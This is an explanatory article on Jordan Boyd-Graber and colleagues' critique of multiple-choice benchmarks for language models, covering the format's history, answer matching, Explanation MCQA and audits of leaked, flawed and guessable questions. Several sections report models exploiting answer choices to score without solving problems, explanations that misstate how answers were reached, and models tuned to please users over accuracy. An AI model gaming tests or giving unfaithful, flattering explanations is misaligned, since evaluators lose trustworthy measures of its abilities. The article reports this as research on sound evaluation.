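# Jordan Boyd-Graber's critique of multiple-choice evaluation of large language models

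## Multiple-choice tests of language models and the 2025 paper

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that researchers rely on this format too much and often use it badly. They think that methods educators developed long ago for testing students could fix much of the trouble. They would keep the format for reading comprehension and for tasks in which a model has to compare given answers, and would have models write and explain their answers for much of the rest.

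The paper's title is a multiple-choice question with the options forced, flawed, fixable and all of the above, and the authors defend the last. "Forced" fits their remark that the format is hard to avoid for anyone who wants to build a popular dataset or prove a model clever. The last option is a small joke, since the authors note elsewhere that educators advise against "all of the above".

### The parts of a question and how a model answers it

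A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of choices, one of which the test's makers have marked as the best answer. One of the paper's examples is a school science question, "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", with the choices (A) fuel, (B) energy, (C) matter and (D) electricity. The question without its choices is the stem, and the marked choice, here energy, is the gold answer. The other three are distractors, wrong choices that the writer has made plausible enough to catch a misunderstanding. A pupil who half remembers the lesson might well pick electricity. In the paper's notation, a question *q* comes with a set of choices *C*, which contains the gold answer *a*, and the distractors are the rest of *C*.

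To put this question to a model, the authors typed an instruction to give just the letter, then the stem, the choices and the word "Answer". The model continued with "(B) energy". A grader can take the letter from the model's reply, as here, or use the probabilities the model assigns to every symbol that might come next. Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues, in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), end the prompt with "The correct answer is:" and count whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable at that point as the model's answer. Balepur and colleagues cite work in which the two procedures gave different answers, even though they are logically equivalent.

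Marking is then simple. Under number-right scoring, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, and the model's accuracy is its average score over all the questions. Random guessing among four choices has an expected score of 25%, and since a wrong guess loses no points, there is never a reason to leave a question blank.

### How the format spread

Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas, worried that teachers' marks on school tests were unreliable and that marking took too long. He created the Kansas Silent Reading Test to address both problems. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, date the test to 1915, while Balepur and colleagues say 1914. One question asked pupils to think of the peelings of apples and oranges and draw a line around the name of the fruit with the thinner peeling. Because pupils selected an answer instead of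 composing one, two teachers could hardly disagree about the mark.

Multiple-choice testing reached a large scale during the First World War. In 1917 a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes began testing US Army recruits, at first through one-to-one interviews, then the usual method for intelligence tests. The committee soon saw that it needed a test that a whole group could take at once. Most parts of the resulting test, the Army Alpha, used multiple-choice questions, and Yerkes and a co-author later put the number of men examined at 1,726,966. Historians doubt that the army made much use of the results, but schools quickly adopted group testing. Clauser and colleagues report that more than three million students took such tests in the 1922–23 school year.

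People still had to mark all these papers by hand. Reynold Johnson, a high school science teacher in Michigan, built an electromechanical device that graded pencil-marked answers, and according to IBM's *Reynold B. Johnson*, a short company biography, the firm hired Johnson in 1934 and brought the IBM 805 Test Scoring Machine to market in 1937. Benjamin Wood, a professor at Columbia University, had pressed IBM to take the idea up. (The company biography also calls Wood the creator of the multiple-choice test, but Kelly's questions were in print well before Wood came to Columbia in 1921.)

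Researchers in language processing first took their multiple-choice questions from human exams. In 2003, Turney, Bigham and colleagues combined four programs to answer synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, including one that consulted an online thesaurus and one that counted web pages (*Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems*). The combination got 97.5% of the 80 questions right, while non-native speakers of English had scored 64.5%. They called the test set "solved" and told later researchers to find harder questions. A benchmark is now called saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them.

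The same study contains an early hint that accuracy can hide differences between systems. Three ways of combining the programs scored 80.0%, 80.2% and 82.0% on 100 synonym questions, practically a tie. Turney and colleagues then considered negative marking, which subtracts points for wrong answers and allows the test-taker to abstain. With one point for a right answer and half a point off for a wrong one, two of the methods would have earned 71 and 73 points. The third would have earned only 57.5, because its confidence in its answers was too low and it skipped many questions.

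At first, nearly all researchers who gave multiple-choice questions to large language models used a method that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls cloze prompting. The model never sees the list of choices. For the question about heat, light and sound, the researcher runs the model once with "fuel" after the stem, once with "energy", and so on, and records the probability the model assigns to each answer. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. But an answer can be improbable, whether or not it is correct, because it is long and each further word lowers the probability of the whole, or because it uses rare words, as a line from Shakespeare does. Researchers corrected for this by taking the *n*th root of the probability of an answer *n* symbols long, or by comparing the answer's probability with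 what it would be without the question, and the model's choice could depend on which correction they used.

Robinson and colleagues instead gave the model the stem and all the lettered choices together and asked for a letter, as on an exam. This takes one run per question instead of four and lets the model compare the choices. They tested the method on 20 datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code. It beat cloze prompting on 16, with an average gain of 9.7 percentage points across the 20 datasets.

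The gain depended on the model, though. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Codex rose from 65.6% with the best form of cloze prompting to 83.0%, while the older GPT-3 fell from 57.4% to 41.4%. GPT-3 had trouble connecting a letter with the choice it stood for. In one example, it answered A when A was pizza, and again when the researchers reversed the list so that A was French beans. A low score under the new method could therefore mean either that a model did not know the answer or only that it could not match letters to choices.

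Later models handled the letters better, and the new method became standard. Balepur and colleagues write that AI companies then began advertising their models with multiple-choice scores, which gave researchers a reason to write more of these tests.

### The authors, and an earlier argument from trivia

Nishant Balepur, Rachel Rudinger and Jordan Boyd-Graber, all then at the University of Maryland, published the paper in July 2025 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in Vienna. Balepur, the first author, was a doctoral student. On a University of Maryland project page, they introduce the paper to lay readers by observing that "most people dislike taking multiple-choice tests" and asking why these should be the default for machines. Boyd-Graber has degrees in history and computer science and first worked on statistical models of the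 topics in large text collections. He became a full professor at Maryland in 2024 and moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2026.

Some years earlier, Boyd-Graber had urged computer scientists to learn from professional question writers. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019; published in 2020) starts from the claim that a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores, is effectively a trivia tournament, because somebody writes questions, people or machines answer them, and the organisers declare a winner. Trivia organisers have decades of practice at running fair contests, while many of the questions in research datasets are written by untrained workers hired over the internet.

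Part of the advice is that people who make a dataset should answer its questions themselves, because if a human can find the answer without understanding the question, a computer will too. Another part is that a question does not help rank systems if every system gets it right, every system gets it wrong, or its gold answer is faulty. In a simulation by Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, a test needed about 2,500 questions to tell two systems apart reliably if all the questions helped distinguish them, and about 15,000 if three quarters did not.

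They also examined a leaderboard gap of about four points between two systems on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. They read 100 of the questions that the higher-scoring system had won and judged about two thirds of the wins spurious. In 56 of the 100, the two systems had given essentially the same answer. The sample was small and the judgement was their own, but two thirds is a large enough share to make a four-point lead look doubtful.

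Neither SQuAD nor Quizbowl, the competition that Boyd-Graber and Börschinger treat as the gold standard, uses multiple-choice questions. In Quizbowl, players interrupt a long question as soon as they can name the answer. Boyd-Graber's critique was therefore at first about careless question writing in general. By 2025 it targeted the multiple-choice format, and it drew mainly on the expertise of educators who study how to test students, where the earlier paper had drawn on that of trivia writers. Trivia organisations still have a small role in the 2025 paper, as possible partners who could supply fresh questions.

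### The argument in three parts, and what it rests on

Balepur and colleagues first criticize the multiple-choice format. They argue that picking the best of several given answers is a poor way to test writing or matters of opinion, differs from what most people ask language models to do, and tests only some kinds of knowledge. They propose two replacements. In constructed response, the model writes a short answer without seeing any choices. In Explanation MCQA (multiple-choice question answering), the model picks a choice and a grader also judges its justification.

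The 2025 paper also identifies four problems with the datasets. One is saturation. Another is contamination (the paper calls it leakage), where test questions are already in a model's training data or on web pages it can search. Many questions also have writing flaws that break educators' rules for writing questions, such as an ambiguous stem or two correct choices. Some contain shortcuts, which are cues in the choices that let a test-taker find the answer marked correct without the skill the question is meant to test. Researchers look for shortcuts with a choices-only test, in which they hide the stem and check whether the model still beats chance. The remedies include rubrics for question writers, scoring rules that discourage guessing, and item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

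The last part concerns the models' mistakes: they change their answers when the wording or layout changes, favour certain answer positions or cultures, and give explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to name the band on a poster in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The model answered A when the correct band, Kiss, was listed first, but also when Gorillaz or Queen was, so its one correct answer may not have come from knowledge of the cartoon. Balepur and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that models learn such habits from shortcuts in their training data, and that better questions would therefore help to correct them.

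The 2025 paper is a position paper that bases its argument on other people's studies and a few estimates of its own, such as how often users ask ChatGPT to judge or compare answers. It reports no large experiment. The examples in its figures are single replies from a model and serve only as illustrations. In one figure, the model chooses "fuel" and then correctly explains that heat, light and sound are forms of energy, but the reply printed in the appendix for the same prompt chooses "energy".

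To gather their literature, the authors ran 25 search phrases and found 1,250 distinct papers in three research collections. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to discard irrelevant ones, then screened the remaining 734 by hand and kept 122. Most of the phrases were neutral, but several were about the "limitations", "weaknesses" or "issues" of multiple-choice testing and none was about its strengths. While writing, they looked for more papers to supplement each point, often in education research. This is a sensible way to build a case, but it cannot show how common the faults are across benchmarks, or whether the proposed repairs work on language models as they do on students.

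The three authors have since worked on parts of both questions with other colleagues. Boyd-Graber's publication page at the University of Maryland lists two studies from 2026: *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that searches benchmarks for faulty questions, and *Check The Scoreboard*, which compares ways to score benchmarks.

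## The case against the format, and written-answer alternatives

Even a flawless multiple-choice question tests a particular skill, recognising the best of several answers that somebody else has written. Balepur and colleagues object to making this the standard way to test a model.

### Three objections to picking an answer

Choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills. Someone who can tell which of four opening paragraphs is best may be unable to write a good one. Balepur and colleagues call the skill of judging given answers validation, and they accept that multiple-choice questions test it well where the facts are not in dispute. Validation is useful, for example when one model grades another's work, but writing and coding require a model to generate something. Balepur and colleagues cite studies in which models' judgements did not match their own output, which is a reason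 to doubt that a model that picks good answers will also write good ones. However, models could be inconsistent on individual questions and still rank in the same order on both kinds of test.

A single gold answer is a problem when the question is a matter of opinion. In one commonsense question from the paper, Ash has retaken a failed test and done better, and the model must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The gold answer is "accomplished", but people who rated the choices for Shramay Palta and colleagues in 2024 found another one more plausible, so a model that chose that one would be marked wrong. Raters preferred an answer other than the gold one in more than 20% of the commonsense questions in that study.

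The next objection is that multiple-choice benchmarks don't reflect everyday use. The authors counted multiple-choice questions as 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford University, 71% of those in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. For everyday use, they drew on a 2023 analysis of ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They estimated that 4.3% of requests asked for an evaluation and 2.9% for a comparison, a total of 7.2%. The benchmark percentages depend on what counts as one task (the 79% includes 21 tasks from a single collection), but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

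These figures describe 2023 and 2024. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) gives similar figures for the same period: 66% of the tasks in Meta's Llama 3.1 announcement, and three of the four datasets in OpenAI's o1-preview announcement.

Use has changed since then. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI now publishes figures based on an automatic classification of a million consumer requests a month. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance had risen to 28.1% by September 2026, while help with programming, mathematics and data analysis had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%. The data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent. Rutgers University's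 *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million conversations that adults in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest subject. Users asked a question in four in five health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

These studies cannot be used to update the 7.2% figure, because they mostly sort requests by subject. OpenAI's classifier, for instance, counts a request to criticise a draft as writing. The studies do weaken the objection a little, because people now use ChatGPT less for writing, and much of what they ask for is information and advice, which is closer to what knowledge benchmarks cover. Still, people who ask for information or advice do not usually supply a set of possible answers to choose from.

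A test also need not resemble the activity it predicts. Nobody reads rows of shrinking letters while driving, yet an optician's chart is a fair guide to who can read a road sign. Balepur and colleagues point out that American graduate schools have been relying less on multiple-choice exams because these cannot fully predict success, but hardly any test predicts anything fully. What matters is whether the models that score higher also serve users better, and the usage figures cannot settle that. (The authors took up part of this question in 2026, when they compared scoring rules with users' preferences.)

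The remaining objection comes from education. Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Multiple-choice questions mostly test the first three, because questions for the upper levels are hard to write. Students sometimes pick the right choice and then reveal in a written answer that they did not understand it. Even in reading comprehension, where the authors think the format works best, a 2013 study by Ozuru and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were related to what students already knew about the passage's subject.

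This seems the weakest of the three objections. Questions that demand reasoning are hard to write, but they exist, such as GPQA's graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics. Evaluating is also one of the upper levels, and Boyd-Graber and his coauthors themselves recommend the format for testing whether a model can judge given answers. A better version of the objection would be that the choices let a model avoid the reasoning a question was meant to require. For example, it can try each of the four numbers offered instead of solving an equation.

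### When the order of the choices changes the answer

Multiple-choice scores also depend on details unrelated to the question. Models change their answers when researchers reorder the choices, as with the *SpongeBob SquarePants* poster, and even when they change only the letters labeling the choices. The model in that example switched from Kiss to Queen when the labels were P, Q and R instead of A, B and C.

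This can distort a ranking. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a four-choice test and picks A on the rest. If the correct answers to the rest are spread evenly over the four positions, it scores 62.5%, the same as it would on average by guessing at random on those questions. If 40% of those answers are at A, it scores 70%. A model that can answer the same half but picks D on the rest would score lower on the same test.

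Balepur and colleagues discuss several possible causes. A model may have memorised a leaked question together with its layout. It may have learned from its training data that certain positions or phrases are often correct. Or it may be able to produce the answer but fail to connect it with the right letter, as GPT-3 did with the pizza and the French beans. Shuffling the choices averages out a preference for one position, but it takes more runs, and the model must still match its answer to a letter. Removing the choices avoids both problems, though a model may still be sensitive to how the question is worded.

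### Taking the choices away

In constructed response, the model is given "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" and must produce "energy" without answer choices. Benchmarks already contain thousands of question stems with gold answers, so Balepur and colleagues suggest converting old questions instead of writing new ones.

Many multiple-choice questions do not work without their choices, such as those that begin "Which of these best describes…". Raman and colleagues discarded questions whose wording referred to the choices or did not end in a full stop or question mark. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which is a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. But a question can pass these checks and still have several good answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language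 Model Evaluation*, therefore had people judge whether each question was specific enough and had a unique answer. Their filter removed more than half the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics, so a converted benchmark tests a different mix of subjects from the original.

Someone or something must then grade the written answer. Ideally a grader would check whether the response is among all the correct answers, including every paraphrase, but for most questions nobody can list them all. A multiple-choice test avoids this difficulty by offering the model one correct answer, the gold answer, among several wrong ones. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the gold answer is hidden from the model being tested and shown to a second model, which decides whether the response means the same thing in the context of the question. The second model can accept "They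 are all types of energy", which a strict comparison of the text would reject. The method fails if a question has correct answers that differ in meaning. For example, if the question is "Name an animal that lays eggs" and the gold answer is "hen", the second model will reject "trout".

Chandak and colleagues first tried the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the problems, then compared each grading method's verdicts with the program's, problem by problem. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. It ranges from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

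| Grading method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a large model, DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small model, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Model marks each choice true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze prompting (most probable choice) | 0.07 |

Under ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were cases where the model got credit for problems it could not solve without the choices. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, very near the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved, so an evaluation can get the average right and still be wrong about many individual questions.

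No program can check answers in ordinary prose, so people graded 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, averaging more than a minute on each. Recent models that compared responses with the gold answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Models that judged without the gold answer did worse, and for the strongest of these, over 80% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as right.

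However, the questions were so specialised that the human graders also had to compare each response with the gold answer. The experiment therefore shows only that models can make this comparison as well as people can. If the gold answer is wrong, both will make the same error.

The new format changed the models' rankings as well as their scores, so their inconsistency does matter for comparing them. Some open models, such as a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, while several of OpenAI's models rose. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across models, and the best model that Chandak and colleagues tested in 2025 got 60%, so the benchmark was further from saturation than its multiple-choice scores suggested. The method cost no more than multiple choice over the 17 models they ran. Models wrote longer responses when they could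 see the choices, because they often solved the problem, failed to find their result in the list and started again.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by offering several answers at once. They recommend also reporting multiple-choice scores, because these are harder to manipulate and a model that excels only when another model grades it would look suspicious. They accept that matching does not work for translation, summaries or program code, where good answers vary too much. Newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, already use matching for short factual answers.

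### What models do with the choices

Scores fall when the choices are removed partly because models lose the benefit of lucky guesses, and Raman and colleagues calculated how much of the fall luck does not explain. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing the choices before a model began to reason, only afterwards, or not at all. To allow for luck, they assumed that a model solves what it can unaided and guesses at random on the rest. A model with accuracy *A* without choices should then score *A* + (1 − *A*)/*k* with *k* choices. For example, a model that solves 60% of the questions unaided should get 70% with four choices. If it gets 90%, its score is 20 points higher than luck would explain.

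All the models above about 50 billion parameters (a measure of size) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they had the choices before reasoning. The gain was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nearly every model still scored higher with the choices even after scores were adjusted for guessing. Strict grading may explain some of the gap, since a program graded the free-response answers and could reject a number for having too many digits. But Chandak and colleagues also found that scores dropped substantially without the choices when they used a more forgiving grader.

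Reasoning models sometimes answered a question correctly with the choices and wrongly without them. Only about 23% of these cases fitted the innocent explanation that the model calculated a slightly wrong number and then picked the nearest choice. The researchers also replaced the correct answer in some questions with a statement that no other choice was correct. The 70-billion-parameter R1 model picked this statement in 58% of the questions where it was true, and chose a wrong answer in the rest. If the model had worked out the answer itself, it should have noticed that the answer was missing.

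Better distractors would be an unreliable fix, because the gold answer is still on the page, and a model that reasons well can work backwards from the choices or eliminate the unlikely ones. MMLU-Pro raised the number of choices from MMLU's four to ten, and the wrong ones were meant to be harder to dismiss. Raman and colleagues compared the two benchmarks with a choices-only test, adjusting for the different odds of guessing right. Most models got less out of the choices in MMLU-Pro, but two models from the French company Mistral got more, and reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro's choices than ordinary models did on MMLU's. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the distractors, because MMLU-Pro also dropped questions that were easy for most models.

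Delaying the choices did work, at least for ordinary models. When a model reasoned from the question stem alone and then had to pick a letter as soon as it was given the choices, its score was a good predictor of its free-text performance. Multiple choice can therefore predict written performance on the same questions, even though the two tasks differ. This is harder to arrange with reasoning models, because most of them cannot pick a letter without first reasoning about the choices.

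The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds that a model's wrong choice is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake. This undermines one of the main reasons for writing careful distractors. When a pupil answers that heat is a form of electricity, a teacher can learn what the pupil misunderstands, but a model may pick the same answer without having that misunderstanding.

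### Asking for an explanation

One-word answers are a poor fit for matters of opinion, and many users want longer ones. For these cases, Balepur and colleagues propose Explanation MCQA, in which the model also justifies its choice and the justification is judged separately. If a model picks the gold answer for a bad reason, its justification shows a gap in its knowledge. A model that misses the gold answer by saying Ash would feel relieved could still earn partial credit if it gives a sensible reason.

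The grader would have to check that the explanation is factually correct, convincing and faithful. The authors use "faithful" in two senses. When they propose the format, they mean that the explanation supports the chosen answer, which a reader can check from the text. When they discuss models' failings, they mean that the explanation reflects how the model reached the answer. A reader cannot see this. For example, a model might pick the correct answer because it is the longest choice and then write a good paragraph of physics to justify it.

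Models' convincing prose makes this worse. In studies the authors cite, judges rated models' explanations above those of paid human writers, and wrong explanations misled users. The authors suspect this is because developers train models more to please users than to be accurate. Models also answered reading questions correctly but gave inaccurate explanations for the smaller questions that made them up, and they struggled to explain why a distractor was wrong.

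How a model arrived at its answer hardly matters if the test is meant to find out whether it can give users a clear and correct explanation. But an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence that the model got the answer by knowing the subject. The model also still sees the choices, so order effects and shortcuts remain. And while a short answer can be checked against a gold answer, an explanation usually has no such reference, so its grader is in much the same position as the judges that accepted too many wrong answers in the study by Chandak and colleagues.

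### Preference ratings and games

The main alternative to multiple choice is to give models typical user requests and have people or other models say which response they prefer. Balepur and colleagues welcome such tests because they come close to real use. But they argue that ratings are hard to collect for every field that multiple-choice tests now cover, and that subjective verdicts are hard to reproduce and easy for developers to game. A fixed gold answer is cheaper and more objective, so they want researchers to improve both kinds of test. Their argument works best for ordinary multiple choice, because some of the risk of gaming returns when a model does the grading, as in answer matching or Explanation MCQA.

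In *AI Should Play Language Games*, a 2026 book chapter, Feng Gu and Boyd-Graber write that easily scored tests do not always show how well a system works in real life. As a third alternative, they favour games played through language, such as Diplomacy and Dungeons & Dragons, because a player has to understand other people and their goals as the conversation changes. In Diplomacy, which is set in pre-war Europe, seven players negotiate alliances, during which any of them may lie, and then all reveal their moves at once.

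Games of this kind can be easy to score. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any language model play Diplomacy. Its creators tested 16 models and combined survival, territory and victory into a single score. Some models played France in 20 games against identical opponents. A game with a fairly small model cost about a dollar. As in the trivia tournaments that Boyd-Graber admired, the rules determine the winner, so no judge has to choose the better-sounding response. But a defeat is harder to learn from than a wrong answer on a science test. France may have lost because the model misread an ally, planned its moves badly or faced an unusually treacherous Germany.

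## Leaked, badly written and guessable questions

A model's wrong answer on a science test is informative only if the question is sound. Balepur and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmark questions are flawed because they have leaked, are badly written, or let a model guess the answer from the choices. In *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the same three authors and seven others tried to count such questions with a toolkit that uses language models as judges to look for all three faults. They ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They also surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

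The researchers tested the judges' reliability by comparing their verdicts with people's. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On benchmark questions, the best judges reached 0.44 for leaked questions, 0.53 for writing flaws and 0.61 for shortcuts. This is only moderate agreement, so the audit's figures are estimates.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Found online | Two or more writing flaws |
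|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Exam writers | 24% | 25% |
| ARC | Exam writers | 38% | 43% |
| AQuA | Exam writers | 17% | 44% |
| MMLU | Exam writers | 45% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with models | 6% | 77% |
| OpenBookQA | Online workers | 4% | 90% |
| PIQA | Online workers | 5% | 92% |
| SocialIQA | Online workers | under 1% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | Online workers | 6% | 96% |
| QASC | Online workers | 6% | 97% |
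| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 47% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | Partly a model | under 1% | 100% |

Exam questions were better written than the others, which supports the 2025 paper's advice to learn from educators. But apart from TruthfulQA, they were also the easiest to find online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites, so borrowing questions from exams also brings more leakage.

### Leaked questions

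A model that saw a test question during training may repeat the answer from memory, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading benchmark. Developers can remove known test questions from their training data, but most companies do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check. Benchmark makers can keep their questions private, though newer training data may still overlap with them.

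Balepur and colleagues prefer to keep replacing the questions, as teachers rewrite an exam so that pupils cannot pass on the answers. Exam boards and trivia organisers write new questions all the time, so the authors suggest that researchers obtain questions from them in exchange for tools for tutoring, checking questions or marking answers. The authors admit this is ambitious. Replacing the questions would also make scores from different years harder to compare, since a new set may be easier or harder than the last.

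BenchMarker has no access to models' training data, so it searches the web for leaked questions. It sends the stem and the gold answer to Google, and GPT-5 checks whether the question appears in the results, word for word or nearly so. A page that only explains the fact being tested, such as that heat is a form of energy, does not count. The researchers tested this method on 229 questions that a person had looked up in four search engines. When GPT-5 flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed more than 40% of the leaked ones, mainly because Google returns fewer results to programs than to people. The true shares of leaked questions may therefore well be higher than the table shows.

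Ten models averaged 0.85 accuracy on the MMLU questions that BenchMarker found online and 0.75 on the rest. Balepur and colleagues conclude that leaked questions tend to inflate accuracy, but the other benchmarks offer little support for this. Scores were higher on the leaked questions in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and in two of those, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, hardly any questions had leaked. Almost half of the TruthfulQA questions had leaked, and the models did slightly worse on those than on the rest (0.76 against 0.78). Even the MMLU gap may have another cause, since the questions that students copy onto flashcards could be easier. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review that covers the toolkit, points out that finding a question online does not prove that a particular model trained on it.

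When the researchers removed all the leaked questions, the ranking of the ten models did not change, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is best. If all ten were trained on the same web pages, leakage could have raised every score without changing the order.

### Badly written questions

One CommonsenseQA question asks where you could get something made of wool that cannot be worn. A fabric store and a clothing factory both seem reasonable, so even a model that understands the question has to guess which one its writers intended. Other questions are ambiguous, lack necessary context or have a wrong gold answer.

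Errors in benchmark questions are fairly common. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Its audit of 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks removed 5.3% of them, including 18.2% of those in MedAraBench. Translated tests are especially at risk because translation can change which answer is correct. Errors also spread when benchmark makers copy questions from older benchmarks along with their wrong gold answers, as Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

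The 2025 paper recommends that dataset makers write and check questions against an educators' rubric, then publish the completed rubric with the dataset so that users can see which faults were found and fixed. BenchMarker uses a list of 19 rules that Marie Tarrant and colleagues applied to nursing exams in 2006. For instance, each question must have exactly one best answer, and every distractor must be plausible, which rules out 1.5 as an answer to a question about a probability. Some other rules cover presentation, such as putting numbers in ascending order and avoiding "none of the above". Each rule has its own prompt, with a definition and six examples, and the researchers assigned each rule to the model that agreed best with human checkers on it. Under Tarrant's standard, a question that breaks two or more rules is unacceptable.

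Every HellaSwag question in the sample broke at least two of the rules, and the average question broke more than 40% of them. One of these violations is by design, because HellaSwag asks a model to choose how a passage continues, and one rule forbids stems that the choices have to complete. The count also treats all violations alike, although a question with its numbers out of order is much less of a problem than one with two correct answers.

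False alarms could inflate the figures too, because each question goes through 19 checks. If the judges wrongly flagged each rule 5% of the time, independently of the others, about a quarter of perfectly written questions would appear to have two or more flaws. On a separate set of exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched the human labels 86% of the time, while a judge that never flagged anything would have matched 93%, because real flaws were rare. The gap between exam questions and the rest is probably too large to be explained by false alarms, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

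Writing flaws did seem to affect the results. Across the 12 benchmarks, models averaged 0.75 on questions with at least two flaws and 0.83 on the others. The flaws also changed the models' ranking, while leaked questions and shortcuts did not. On all the questions, GPT-5 came first with 87.8%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 86.5%. When the researchers removed questions with two or more flaws, Gemini rose to first with 96.1%, ahead of GPT-5 with 95.8%, and Claude fell to fourth.

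A statistical test showed that the overall change in the ranking was larger than chance would produce. Gemini's rise alone is less impressive, because it came second even when the researchers removed the same number of questions at random. Only its move from second to first, by 0.3 points, depended on which questions they removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules, so it helped choose the questions on which it came first. If a model is more likely to rate a question as clear when it can answer it, this would have favoured Gemini.

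*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* raises a more general problem, which is that questions with few flaws may differ from the rest in subject and difficulty. A higher score on them therefore does not prove that bad writing lowered scores on the others. A better experiment would repair the flawed questions and test the same models on both versions.

### Repairs that add new faults

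Repairing questions can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by language models to MMLU questions, and average accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.63. But BenchMarker's judges found that the share of questions with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. Some increase was likely, since going from four choices to ten leaves more room for mistakes. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The gold answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Models split between the two, so the question became harder without testing any more physics.

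GoldenSwag, a revised version of HellaSwag, also had mixed results. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%.

The researchers also asked three language models to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, and told them which flaws the judges had found. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original did not. Balepur and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of checking and repair, and they advise against relying on their toolkit without human review. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes another automatic check, which finds flawed questions more often than random inspection does but misses too many to replace a full review.

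### Answering without the question

Even a well-written question is a poor test if a model can find the answer without reading it. For the 2024 paper *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four openly available models only the answer choices from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answer away.

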